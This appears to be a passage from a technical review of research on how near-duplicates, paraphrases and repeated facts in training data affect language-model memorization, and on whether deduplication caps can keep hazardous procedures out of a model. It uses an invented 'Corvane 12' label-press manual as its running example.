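Spacing the four changes evenly reduced the score only to 0.86, but it shortened the longest run shared by any two versions from an average of 61 tokens to 41, too short for the 50-token rule to catch. Accidental edits are rarely so evenly spaced, so the rule should catch a larger share of near-copies on the web than of these traps.

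The later paper, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, appeared in the journal *Nature Communications* in January and put a number on the effect. The researchers trained models on between one and ten exact copies of each passage and recorded the detection scores. They then found how many exact copies would give the same score as one exact copy plus nine near-copies. If the answer is *v*, each near-copy has a weight of

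ρ = (v − 1) / 9.

A weight (ρ) of 1 means a near-copy counts as much as an exact copy, and 0 means it adds nothing. In one run with 10 tokens changed, *v* was 6.36, so each near-copy had a weight of about 0.60. The table gives averages over five runs for GPT-Neo 1.3B, and its last column shows the effective number of copies, 1 + 9ρ.

| Tokens changed, out of 100 | Weight of each near-copy | Effective copies |
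|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 9.1 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 6.8 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 5.1 |
| 50 | 0.19 | 2.7 |
| 75 | 0.08 | 1.7 |

Three other models, from Google, Microsoft and Meta, gave similar results. For near-copies with 5 to 10 changed tokens, a reasonable range for the weight is 0.6 to 0.8. One exact copy and nine such near-copies then count as

1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4 to 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2 copies.

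A developer who counted only exact matches would record one copy and expect 4 exposures over four passes, but the model would learn as much as it would from 26 to 33 exposures.

Reformatting also left much of the effect in place. Inserting a random token after every 20 tokens of the passage, much as a numbered list does, gave each near-copy a weight of 0.83. With ten random tokens at each break, the weight was 0.70. Even when the 20-token pieces were scattered separately through the training data, each set of pieces had a weight of 0.48. The weight was more sensitive to changes in order, and reversing just 10% of the token pairs reduced it to about 0.53.

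A high weight does not mean that anyone could extract the passage. The researchers also gave GPT-Neo 2.7B the first half of each passage and measured how closely its output matched the second half, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.11 after a single copy, 0.20 when the nine near-copies had 10 changed tokens, and 0.34 after ten exact copies. Near-copies made the output more accurate, but even after ten exact copies, the model recited only 5 passages in 100 perfectly.

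The experiments also differ from ordinary pretraining. The models were small and already trained, and all ten versions of a passage were in the same book. Copies from the web would be much further apart in a training run, giving the model more time to forget each one.

### Wording matters more than meaning

Shilov and colleagues found that near-copies with the same meaning as the original strengthened memorization only slightly more than near-copies that made no sense. They had expected a much larger difference. With 10 tokens changed, plausible replacements gave a weight of 0.65 and random ones 0.54. Changing five more tokens lowered the weight by about as much as switching from plausible replacements to random ones.

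Paraphrases had less effect still. The researchers made near-copies by asking three chat models to reword each passage. The weights were 0.13 for paraphrases by Llama 3 8B, 0.21 for Mistral 7B and 0.34 for GPT-4o. Paraphrases that copied more of the original wording had higher weights. On average, GPT-4o's versions kept 29% of the original's four-token sequences, compared with 8% for Llama's. A passage with 15 random words in it, which barely made sense, strengthened memorization more than any of the paraphrases.

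Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that larger models trained from scratch may respond more to meaning. Their test also measures only how well a model remembers a particular wording. A model could learn all three Corvane settings from paraphrases without remembering the manual's sentences any better.

For hazardous details, it also matters which words change. The experiments replaced tokens at random, but a person who retypes a procedure usually keeps its numbers. If nine near-copies of the Corvane manual all give the glue temperature as 64 degrees, that number appears ten times in the training data, counting the original, and each near-copy may contribute almost as much to memorizing it as an exact copy would. If the nine give different temperatures, the model will learn the manual's general wording well but may learn the number less reliably. Something like this probably happened with the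 dumpster-rental pages in the Pile.

### Near-copies in a deduplicated corpus

Shilov and colleagues measured how common near-copies are in SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens. Its compilers had already removed near-duplicate documents, which cut the original collection almost in half. The researchers chose 100 passages that each still had about 1,000 exact copies, searched 5% of the corpus for near-copies, and scaled up the results. On average, each passage had another 4,000 near-copies within 14 token edits, and more than 20,000 within 50.

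They then estimated that the 50-token rule would leave about 2,500 near-copies per passage within 20 edits, and about 6,000 within 30. If each near-copy counts as 0.3 of an exact copy, the minimum the experiments suggest for this range, those 6,000 would have the effect of 1,800 exact copies, which is more than the number of exact copies the rule deletes. This figure is rough because nobody has tested whether weights measured with nine near-copies add up in the same way for thousands.

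Most passages with 1,000 copies are not the kind that worries safety researchers. Examples from SlimPajama include software licences and a series of Wikipedia articles about French communes that follow the same template. Passages with about 100 exact copies are a little closer to that kind, and including near-copies within 20 edits raised their total tenfold. The study's researchers did not examine passages with only a few exact copies, and they expected random passages to have few near-copies.

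In an earlier count in the Pile, Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of the passages that occurred between 32 and 1,024 times had at least one near-copy with no more than four changed tokens, and 10% had more near-copies than exact copies. These are minimum figures, because the search covered only passages that were themselves repeated. Some of the recall that Carlini and colleagues measured in older research must therefore have come from near-copies.

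Chatbot conversations are another source of near-copies if developers train on them. An Imperial College London article about the research, *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026), gives the example of colleagues on a confidential project. One asks a chatbot to improve a summary, another to rewrite some slides, and a third to draft talking points. Each request contains a different version of the same information, so a search for exact duplicates would find nothing to remove.

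### Completing text that the developer deleted

The experiments so far added near-copies to the training data. *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?* (Ken Liu, 2025) describes the reverse experiment, which Liu and his colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They trained a model and collected passages it could complete word for word. They then deleted every exact occurrence of those passages from the training data, trained a new model from scratch, and gave it the openings of the deleted passages. The new model could still complete up to 40% of the passages.

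Liu and his colleagues attribute these completions to near-duplicates that the deletion missed and to ordinary prediction. A model can continue "Part I, Part II, Part III" with "Part IV" without remembering a particular page. But prediction is unlikely to produce a procedure with arbitrary settings, so a model that still recited one after such a deletion would almost certainly have learned it from near-copies.

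Deletion worked for the other 60% or so. A stricter filter, which removed any training sequence that overlapped with a passage by even a few tokens, reduced the share of passages that the new model could complete to about 1%.

In a second experiment, a model learned to recite a passage without training on any of its short token sequences. The researchers took text the model had never seen and made versions with random capital letters, missing pieces or unrelated words mixed in. After a few steps of further training on these versions, the model could complete the original word for word. The researchers designed the versions to evade matching, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens by accident. But plain reformatting can have some of the same effect. A manual printed entirely in capitals breaks into different tokens from one in ordinary type, so a program that compares tokens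 would find almost no overlap unless it first converted both to lower case.

### The cost of stricter matching

A developer can find more near-copies by accepting weaker matches, but will also remove more unique text. With 58 bands of 2 hashes, MinHash would have an even chance of matching the two 1,000-word pages that quote the same procedure. It would be just as likely to match two unrelated pages that share a 200-word licence. Because MinHash removes whole documents, each deletion would also discard 800 words that might appear nowhere else. Wang and colleagues warn against lowering the threshold for this reason.

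The way developers group matches could make the losses much larger. Penedo and colleagues put two documents in the same group if both match a third, and keep one document from each group. If one page shares a licence with a second, and the second shares a cookie notice with a third, all three end up in one group. Chains of such weak matches could join thousands of unrelated pages, and only one would be kept.

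Matching shorter exact sequences avoids deleting whole pages. A 20-token rule would catch most of the hobbyist's version of the Corvane procedure, including the glue temperature and the running time. But Shilov and colleagues found that even this rule would leave thousands of near-copies with weights of at least 0.2 per passage in SlimPajama. They also warn that removing short sequences can break up the documents that contain them. Penedo and colleagues tried deleting all but one copy of every repeated line in FineWeb, which removed 78% of the tokens and produced a worse model.

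Wang and colleagues use a different kind of loose match. They split documents into sentences or lines, replace every number with a placeholder, and count how often each sentence or line then occurs in the whole corpus. Two manuals that differ only in their settings count as copies, so a cap would cover both. But the manuals for the Corvane 12 and the Corvane 14 would also count as copies, and a developer who kept only one would delete correct information about the other machine. The same could happen with two drugs whose instructions differ only in the dose. Wang and colleagues exempt computer code from this step because its numbers may be meaningful, and they decide how many copies to keep based on the text's length and frequency.

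Loose matching is much safer if the developer applies it only to a list of known procedures. Shilov and colleagues measured edit distance directly when they searched SlimPajama for near-copies of 300 passages. Searching 5% of the corpus took 96 hours on 80 processors, so searching all of it would take about 154,000 processor-hours. That is feasible for a few hundred passages, but comparing every pair of passages in the corpus is not. A person could also check the matches before deleting them. However, the developer would first have to decide which procedures are dangerous, which a general frequency limit doesn't require. A developer who had found every version of a dangerous procedure would also have little reason to keep even one.

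## The same information repeated in different words

Deduplication counts strings, but a model can learn a setting from any sentence that states it. Suppose ten web pages each mention the glue temperature of the Corvane 12 once, in the middle of text about other things:

1. Warm the glue pot to 64 degrees.
2. I keep the glue on my Corvane 12 at 64.
3. Glue temperature, Corvane 12: 64°.
4. If your Corvane 12 labels peel, check that the pot has reached sixty-four degrees.
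5. How hot should the adhesive be? For this press, 64.
6. The technician found our Corvane's glue at 58 and turned it up to the proper 64.
7. Sur la Corvane 12, chauffez la colle à 64 degrés.
8. Corvane 12 glue flows evenly at 64 degrees and drags at 60.
9. Corvane 12 owners: the dial is wrong, so use a thermometer and aim for 64.
10. The Corvane 12 takes its glue four degrees hotter than the Corvane 10, which needs 60.

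Eight of these print "64", one spells it out, and the last requires the reader to add four to 60. No two share three consecutive words. Hashing, MinHash and a suffix array would remove none of the ten pages. A developer who capped repeated text at a single copy would still train the model on the temperature ten times per pass, or 40 times in four passes.

Shilov and colleagues found that paraphrases do little to help a model remember the original wording, so the tests that matter here check whether the model can state the value.

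### Varied wording makes facts easier to retrieve

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and wrote biographies that gave six details about each, such as birth date, university and employer. They trained small models from scratch on the biographies, then trained them further on questions and answers about half of the people. Finally, they tested the models on questions about the other half, whose details had appeared only in the biographies.

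When each person had only one biography and the details were always in the same order, the model could continue the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. The table shows how accuracy changed when the biographies varied.

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five rewordings, fixed order | 41% |
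| Same sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five rewordings, sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

Repeating a single version more often did not help. A model over five times as large, trained on each biography 1,350 times, still could not answer the questions. But translating the biographies into French raised accuracy to about 40%.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to identify each detail from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on only one version of each biography, the classifier could identify a person's employer only at the word just before the employer's name. The model had linked the employer to the details that came before it, and hardly at all to the person. When the model had trained on five reworded and shuffled versions, the classifier could identify all six details almost perfectly as soon as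 the person's name appeared.

A model trained only on the Corvane manual might therefore write "64" after the sentence about belt tension but fail to answer a question about the glue. Training on the ten pages above would teach it to associate the number with the machine's name. If so, deduplication makes a model less likely to recite the manual, but the model can still learn the answer from pages that word it differently.

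A model may still be able to retrieve a procedure that appears in only one wording. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions about half of the people into the original training, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography. Questions and answers made up 80% of that training data, far more than in any web corpus. In another experiment, they varied the biographies of only some people, and the model became much better at answering questions about the rest. The web has varied descriptions of many machines, so a model might learn from them how to retrieve the settings of a press that has only one manual.

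### Reworded biographies in a larger model

Wei and colleagues ran a similar test under more realistic conditions, with 100 billion tokens of mostly ordinary web text. They trained two extra Hubble models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on data in which each repetition of a biography was worded differently. A biography that appeared 256 times in the original models' training data now appeared in 256 versions. A chat model wrote the versions, and a program rejected any that left out a detail.

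The results depended on what the attacker knew. An attacker who had all the other details and picked the missing one from a list succeeded 100% of the time against the 8-billion-parameter model trained on exact copies, and 89% of the time against the one trained on rewordings. But when the attacker had only the person's name, the model trained on rewordings revealed more at high repetition. This is consistent with the experiments with invented biographies, in which exact copies tied a detail to the text around it and varied copies tied it to the name.

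The advantage did not appear in the smaller model, which could not write out the details from a name alone after training on rewordings. Commercial models are far larger than either model tested, so the 8-billion-parameter result is probably the better guide to them, though two sizes are weak evidence of a trend. The program's check also kept the details in recognizable form, so the experiment did not test a case like the tenth Corvane page, where the model would have to do the addition itself.

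Wei and colleagues also inserted paraphrases of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, but here both models did no better than guessing on the original questions. The models may have been too weak to apply what they learned from the paraphrases, since an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of text without insertions scores only 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

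*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found stronger transfer in models trained further on reworded test questions. Accuracy rose by up to 22 percentage points on MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, but did not rise on a comparison test. The paper also reports that reworded test questions were widespread in the training data of Olmo 3, although its developers had worked hard to remove duplicates.

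### How long reworded facts last

Exact copies and rewordings could also differ in how quickly a model forgets them. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed the training of partly trained OLMo models and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. They inserted 40 passages ten times in identical form, 40 in ten different wordings, and 40 only once, spacing the repeated exposures 100 training steps apart. After each step, they measured the probability the model gave to the correct ending of a sentence, both in the original wording and in a paraphrase.

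Each exposure raised the probability sharply, and the gain then faded as the model trained on other text. Exact copies produced larger jumps than rewordings, even on the paraphrased sentences, but the model lost those gains faster. By step 2,000, about a thousand steps after the last exposure, ten rewordings and ten exact copies had left the 7-billion-parameter model with similar gains.

The share of the gain that remains falls by a roughly constant amount each time the number of steps since the last exposure grows tenfold:

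share left after t₂ steps ≈ share left after t₁ steps − a × log₁₀(t₂ / t₁).

The table gives *a* for the paraphrased sentences, and a higher *a* means faster forgetting. For example, when *a* is 0.25, a model that still has 60% of its gain after 100 steps has 35% after 1,000.

| Model and tokens already seen | Exact copies | Rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, 170 billion | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 7B, 500 billion | 0.25 | 0.23 |
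| 7B, 1.5 trillion | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 7B, 500 billion, smaller batches | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 1B, 500 billion | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 1B, 1.5 trillion | 0.20 | 0.19 |

Chang and colleagues conclude that models tend to forget reworded facts more slowly, and they offer this as a reason why deduplication improves models. The advantage in their results is small, and it disappears or reverses in half of the rows.

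Their other proposal is more encouraging for frequency limits. If the downward line continues, the gain eventually reaches zero, and a fact that recurs only after that point would never build up in the model. For rewordings in the 7-billion-parameter model at 500 billion tokens, the line reaches zero after about 87 billion tokens. Ten Corvane pages spread evenly over a run of 10 trillion tokens would be a trillion tokens apart, so the model would forget each one long before the next. The model would need about 115 evenly spaced pages to retain anything.

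That estimate extrapolates far beyond the data. The researchers tracked forgetting for only about 6 billion tokens, and they warn that the real threshold probably varies from fact to fact. They also measured probabilities rather than answers. In addition, pages are rarely spread evenly through the training data, and upsampling technical text at the end of training would bring several of them close together.

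### Facts in ordinary training data

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) studied real-world facts by taking trivia questions and counting the training documents that mentioned both the subject of each question and its answer. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted every document that mentioned both Dante and Florence, whatever the wording. The accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with about ten such documents to above 55% on those with about 10,000.

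People who answered a comparable set of questions with the source text in front of them did best on those about the rarest subjects, which suggests that these questions aren't inherently harder. The researchers also tested cause and effect by deleting the relevant documents for a sample of questions and retraining a 4.8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but barely changed on those with few, because the original model had rarely answered them correctly.

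Newer models still show this dependence. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a review by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), describes persistent failures on rarely stated knowledge, even though scaling has improved average performance. Limiting the number of *statements* of a hazardous setting would therefore probably work, if a developer could enforce the limit.

Dilution looks less promising for information repeated in different words than it does for a single passage. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues compared five corpora collected by different teams and found that the same facts tended to be common or rare in each, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. A developer who dilutes the ten Corvane pages with another web corpus may well add more pages that state the same temperature.

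In *FICTIONALQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) tried to separate memory for wording from memory for facts. They had a chat model invent 100 events, list the people and places involved in each on a fact sheet, and write about the event in five styles, including news articles and blog posts. They then trained existing models further on a mixture of 5% invented text and 95% web text, and tested them with multiple-choice questions.

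Models memorized the fact sheets fastest but gained least from them on the questions, while the varied documents helped more. This fits the finding that a model can recite a text without being able to use it. But the training set had only about 66 sheets, so training repeated each one far more often than it repeated each document. The difference could come from the repetition as much as from the list format.

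The evidence that the model learned facts from the documents is weaker still. Its accuracy on questions about events in the training data rose from 31.9% to 45.3%, but its accuracy on events it had never read about rose almost as much, from 30.5% to 43.4%. That leaves a gain of about half a percentage point from the facts themselves. The rest probably came from learning what the right answers tended to look like. Many of the wrong choices were easy to rule out, and one stray answer, "Western and Eastern", appeared in nearly a third of the questions.

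### Translations and more capable models

Training on a page changes every parameter of the model by a small amount. The *gradient* is the list of those changes, before the optimizer scales them, and two pages with similar gradients push the model in similar directions. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, compared the gradients of 1,000 educational web pages with those of the same pages in Chinese, French and German. For gradients *g* and *h*, the similarity is

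cos(g, h) = (g · h) / (|g| |h|),

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they have nothing in common.

In weaker models, a page and its translation often had less similar gradients than two unrelated English pages, because language affected the gradients more than content did. In more capable models, the page and its translation consistently had more similar gradients than the unrelated pages. This similarity also grew during training, and larger models reached a given level of similarity in fewer steps. Kazdan and colleagues infer that translations and other rewordings increasingly act like exact duplicates as models improve.

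The mosaic-memory experiments, in which memorization depended much more on wording than on meaning, do not contradict this. They tested how well small models remembered one particular string, while Kazdan and colleagues measured the direction of an update and did not test recall.

The gradient result is also weak evidence about how models learn single facts. A gradient averages over a whole page, so two versions of a page about label presses would have similar gradients even if one gave the wrong temperature. To learn whether rewordings teach arbitrary numbers better as models grow, researchers would have to add reworded manuals to the training data of models of several sizes, then ask the models for the settings. The closest existing test is Hubble's, which used biographies and two model sizes. The larger model gained more from rewordings, which agrees with the trend in the gradients.

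Kazdan and colleagues also argue that rewordings make large models worse in general, but they did not test this directly. Their models, with at most 344 million parameters, were too small to recognize rewordings, so they used exact repeats instead.

### Rewriting the web

Developers increasingly use language models to reword web pages and then train on the results, because good human-written text is in limited supply. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend this based on their experiments with biographies, particularly for "rare but critical data". They add that small models can do the rewriting, even if they don't already know the facts.

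A page that clearly describes a hazardous procedure is also rare and detailed, so unless someone excludes it, following the advice would make it easier for a model to use.

Each rewrite also adds to the exposure count. If the training data included the ten Corvane pages and five rewrites of each, the model would be exposed to the glue temperature 10 × 6 × 4 = 240 times over four passes. Deduplication would remove almost nothing, because rewriting is meant to produce new text.

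Measurements of a real corpus suggest that rewriting adds less variety in meaning than in wording. Kazdan and colleagues measured how close each document's embedding was to its nearest neighbour. In a deduplicated collection of educational web pages, neighbours became closer much faster than the earlier trend once the sample passed about 10 million documents. In Recycling-the-Web, a corpus of 44 million machine-written documents, the same change came at about a tenth of that sample size.

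This source of repetition is at least easy to trace, because the developer knows which page each rewrite came from and can count all the versions as copies of that page without comparing their text. The developer could also run hazard filters before rewriting, when there is only one version to catch. Neither step would show that the ten original pages contain the same information.

### Counting facts instead of strings

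To do that, a program would have to reduce each statement to the same record: Corvane 12, glue temperature, 64 degrees. It would have to identify "this press" as the Corvane 12, read numbers written in words and in French, and recognize 147 degrees Fahrenheit as the same setting. It would also have to tell "aim for 64" from "never go as high as 64", and do the sum on the tenth page.

The document counts in the trivia study came from a crude version of such a program. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues used software that matches names in a text to entries in a database derived from Wikipedia. The software took about three weeks to process 2.1 terabytes on a machine with 128 processor cores. At roughly four bytes per token, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would take the same machine about 86 weeks. It would take 100 such machines less than a week, which a large developer could afford.

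Accuracy is the harder problem. The researchers read 300 of the documents that the software had marked as relevant. Only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, 27% had some relevant information, and 40% were false matches. A developer who used these counts to enforce a cap would delete many pages that never stated the fact. For obscure procedures, the software would miss pages that did state it, because it cannot match a machine that has no encyclopedia entry or a detail like "64 degrees" that is not a named thing.

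A language model could read the pages more intelligently, but it would cost much more to run. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* recommends a small model trained to judge whether two items have the same meaning, instead of a cut-off on embedding similarity. That suits test questions, which are short and self-contained. But the ten Corvane pages are mostly about other things, so the program would first have to find the one relevant sentence in each.

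Even if a developer could count every statement of a fact perfectly, it could not apply one cap to all facts. Many useful documents mention common facts, and Kandpal, Deng and colleagues had to delete about 30% of their corpus to remove the documents relevant to 100 questions in each frequency band. A developer could delete single sentences instead, but a model whose training data stated the boiling point of water only ten times would be a poor chemistry tutor. The cap would have to apply to a list of hazardous facts, and a list precise enough to search for would contain the hazardous details, so the developer would have to guard the list as carefully as the pages it was meant to remove.

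## Theory and synthetic-data tests of a safe number of copies

In most of the experiments so far, recall rose gradually with exposure, so there is no obvious place to set a cap. A cap would be easy to justify if models stored nothing they had seen fewer than some fixed number of times, and one set of experiments using data about invented people found something closer to such a threshold.

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on ordinary web text mixed with made-up biographies. Each biography gave a person's randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, in sentences whose wording and order changed every time it appeared. To test recall, they gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checked whether it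 continued with exactly the right answer.

The table shows results for models with 70 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens that included 320,000 biographies of about 100 tokens each. Random guessing would score 0.44%.

| Biographies' share of the training data | Times the model saw each biography | Details recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 0.4% |
| 20% | 200 | 0.4% |
| 25% | 250 | 0.8% |
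| 30% | 300 | 7.3% |
| 35% | 350 | 27.5% |
| 40% | 400 | 40.4% |
| 45% | 450 | 58.1% |

Gu and colleagues tested whether the models with low shares just needed more training by training the model with a 20% share for 16 times as long. By the end it had seen each biography about 3,000 times, and it still recalled almost none of them. So even within this one experiment, no fixed number of exposures separates safe from unsafe, since 450 were plenty for memorization at a 45% share but 3,000 were too few at 20%. Memorization depended on how closely the exposures followed one another. Each biography appeared about once every 160 million tokens at a 20% share, and about once every 107 million at 30%.

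The threshold for memorization can be very sharp. In a model with 410 million parameters, Gu and colleagues kept biographies at 20% of the training data and varied the number of people described. With 800,000 people, the model recalled 1.2% of the details. With 720,000 people, each person appeared only 11% more often, but the model recalled 39.8%. A developer who set a cap just below such a threshold would have almost no margin for copies that the search had missed.

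Replacing deleted text with extra passes over the rest is especially risky near such a threshold. If a developer deletes half of a collection of technical manuals and samples the other half twice as often, the model could learn settings that it otherwise would not have learned.

Short summaries had a similar effect. Gu and colleagues took real Wikipedia biographies and added one-line entries with only a name, birth date and occupation. When the entries amounted to 10% of the biographies' length, the model learned four times as many facts, and at 30% it learned 20 times as many. A parts dealer's table that lists "Corvane 12: 38 N, 64°, 7 min" could likewise help a model learn the label press's settings, since it repeats all three in a dozen or so tokens.

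### Why a model would ignore a repeated fact

Gu and colleagues attribute the threshold to the limited number of bits a model can store. Training pushes the model to use those bits where they lower the loss most. The researchers compare this to the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable goods that fit in a small bag.

Web text can always use more storage, though each further bit helps less. If a model spends *M* bits on web text, its loss there is roughly

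web loss = C + A / Mᵅ,

where *C* is the loss that no model can avoid, and *A* and *α* are constants. The slope of this curve gives the value of one more bit:

gain from one more bit on web text = αA / Mᵅ⁺¹.

The model could instead spend that bit on a fact, such as the Corvane's glue temperature. If a fraction *f* of all the predictions in training call for this fact, then the bit lowers the average loss by *f*. When web text makes up nearly all of the data, the fact is worth storing only if

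f > αA / Mᵅ⁺¹.

This condition does not include the length of training, which would explain why 3,000 exposures did not help. Model size matters because a larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text. Its next bit of capacity gains less there, so rarer facts become worth storing.

To test the exponent, Gu and colleagues trained models of several sizes on 10,000 biographies, some of which appeared far more often than others. For each model, they found the frequency below which recall dropped under 80%. This threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152. The predicted exponent was 1.283, because *α* for their web text was 0.283. A model ten times larger should therefore learn facts that are about 14 times rarer, or 19 times rarer if the predicted exponent is right.

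The table gives a rough extrapolation of what this would mean for a cap in a training run of 10 trillion tokens, based on the 70-million-parameter model's threshold of one exposure per 107 million tokens.

| Parameters | Threshold with the measured exponent | Threshold with the predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 464 exposures | 254 exposures |
| 70 billion | 33 exposures | 13 exposures |
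| 700 billion | 2 exposures | less than 1 exposure |

The last row describes a model 10,000 times larger than the one it starts from, so the exact figures are not very reliable. But in Hubble, too, the larger model memorized text from fewer copies. A cap of 100 exposures would be cautious for the smallest model in the table and far too loose for the other two.

Hubble also allows a rough check of the theory. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the extrapolation gives a threshold of one exposure every 25 to 47 billion tokens. The best-informed attack on Hubble's biographies succeeded almost every time when copies were about 6 billion tokens apart, as the theory predicts. But four copies in 500 billion tokens, or one every 125 billion, still detectably lowered the model's loss on those biographies. A model may therefore retain traces of a fact that falls below the threshold, even if it can't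 recall the fact.

Thresholds for real facts are harder to estimate. Gu and colleagues tested released models on PopQA, using visits to a subject's Wikipedia page to estimate how often the subject appeared in the training data. Larger models could usually answer questions about less popular subjects, but the relationship was loose. When the researchers used it to estimate GPT-4's size, the 95% confidence interval ran from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion parameters. Estimating a threshold from a model's size would be similarly uncertain.

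*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how accurately a model reproduced the bibliographic details of academic papers, using citation counts as a proxy for how often the model had seen each paper. The model began to shift from inventing plausible details to recalling exact ones at about 90 citations, but recall became nearly perfect only above 1,248, about 14 times as many. Gu and colleagues expect some blurring of the threshold, because real facts differ in how hard they are to learn and so have different thresholds.

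### Room for a small procedure

The biographies contained far more information than a hazardous procedure would. If their birth dates span the same range as in the earlier biographies by Allen-Zhu and Li, each one contains about 47 bits of arbitrary information, and 320,000 of them contain about 15 million bits. That could be a tenth of what a 70-million-parameter model can store. The Corvane's three settings contain about 17 bits if they could be any two two-digit numbers and a single digit. Even 150 arbitrary two-digit settings would contain only about 1,000 bits.

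To measure how much a model can hold, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random sequences of tokens. Random tokens follow no rules, so a model can predict them only by storing them. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes

64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits.

As the researchers added more sequences, the total information a model stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 28.8 billion bits, and a 1,000-bit procedure would take up about one 29-millionth of that capacity.

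Other estimates are lower. In a later paper in their *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu and Li found that models stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each invented fact 1,000 times, and 1 bit after 100 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 4 bits from earlier work, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the method of Morris and colleagues and found 0.78. The choice of estimate hardly matters here, because even at 0.78 bits per parameter the procedure would fill only one part in 6 million of the larger model's capacity.

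However, a model has far too little capacity to store most of its training data. If an 8-billion-parameter model divided 28.8 billion bits evenly over 15 trillion tokens, the Corvane manual's 100 tokens would get about a fifth of a bit. Morris and colleagues also trained models on carefully deduplicated web text. With enough text, the models completed passages from the training data no more often than passages they had never seen, so all the apparent recall was ordinary prediction. A single copy of an average passage therefore looks safe. But the models were small, and the test used a random sample of text, so it could easily miss a few passages that a model had stored.

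According to the theory, the threshold applies even to something as small as a procedure, because a model stores each bit only if that bit is worth the capacity it uses. The experiment with 10,000 biographies supports this. They contained under half a million bits, less than 1% of the capacity of a 70-million-parameter model, and the models still failed to learn the rarest ones.

The theory assumes that the model uses its capacity perfectly, though, and a real model may not. If an 8-billion-parameter model stored a 1,000-bit procedure that was not worth the space, the avoidable part of its loss on web text would rise by about one part in 100 million. That difference is too small to measure, and it is hard to see how it would cause training to remove the procedure. Whether the procedure stays would depend more on how often later training happens to overwrite it.

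Large models seem to forget less between exposures. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, inserted examples of two artificial tasks into the training data of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. The small models learned a little from each batch of examples, then lost it while training on ordinary text. The larger ones kept enough to build on with the next batch. On the parameters that mattered most for one task, updates from ordinary text had an average cosine similarity of 0.10 with the task's direction in a 20-million-parameter model, but less than 0.0001 in a 1-billion-parameter model. Ordinary training therefore barely disturbed what the larger model had learned.

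Huang and colleagues also found that a model learned less from 100 examples in every hundredth batch than from one example in every batch, although the total was the same. A count of exposures doesn't capture this difference in spacing. Their tasks had a general pattern to discover, so the result might not hold for arbitrary settings, which have no such pattern.

Allen-Zhu and Li found that unrelated text makes rare facts harder to store. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were "junk", a model that had seen each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful information as it did without the junk. With 1,000 exposures, the reduction was only a factor of 1.3. More exposures did not help in the experiments of Gu and colleagues, possibly because real web text contains more to learn than the junk did and so takes up more of the model's capacity.

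Allen-Zhu and Li reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold by putting a special token at the start of every useful passage. They compare this to starting each Wikipedia paragraph with the site's domain name. The model learned on its own to prioritize storing text with this label. If a corpus marks each page with its source, a hazardous manual on a site full of reliable specifications might be memorized after fewer exposures than the same manual elsewhere.

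### Models that get better at memorizing

A fixed cap also doesn't account for when the model sees a copy, which greatly changed the copy's effect in experiments reported by Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026). In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, they trained models on 100,000 random strings of 100 bits each, some of which appeared much more often than others, and counted a string as memorized once a model predicted 90% of its bits. The models memorized the common strings first and the rarer ones later, after fewer presentations of each.

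To test whether the models had improved at memorizing in general, Nguyen and colleagues replaced every string with a new one partway through training. Accuracy fell to chance, then recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. The largest single-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some of the new strings after a single presentation. The researchers call this improvement *meta-memorization*. They estimate that the amount a model stored per training step grew as training time to a power between 2 and 6, up to a limit that was higher for larger models. Even at a power of 2, doubling the training time would quadruple the amount stored per step.

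Their explanation involves two parts of the model: attention layers, which collect information from earlier in a text, and feed-forward layers, which process it. After the switch, the model had forgotten the original strings. When the researchers restored the old feed-forward layers but kept the new attention layers, the model regained some of its lost recall. This suggests that the feed-forward layers store the strings themselves. The attention layers learn a way to identify which string the model is reading, and that method also works on new strings.

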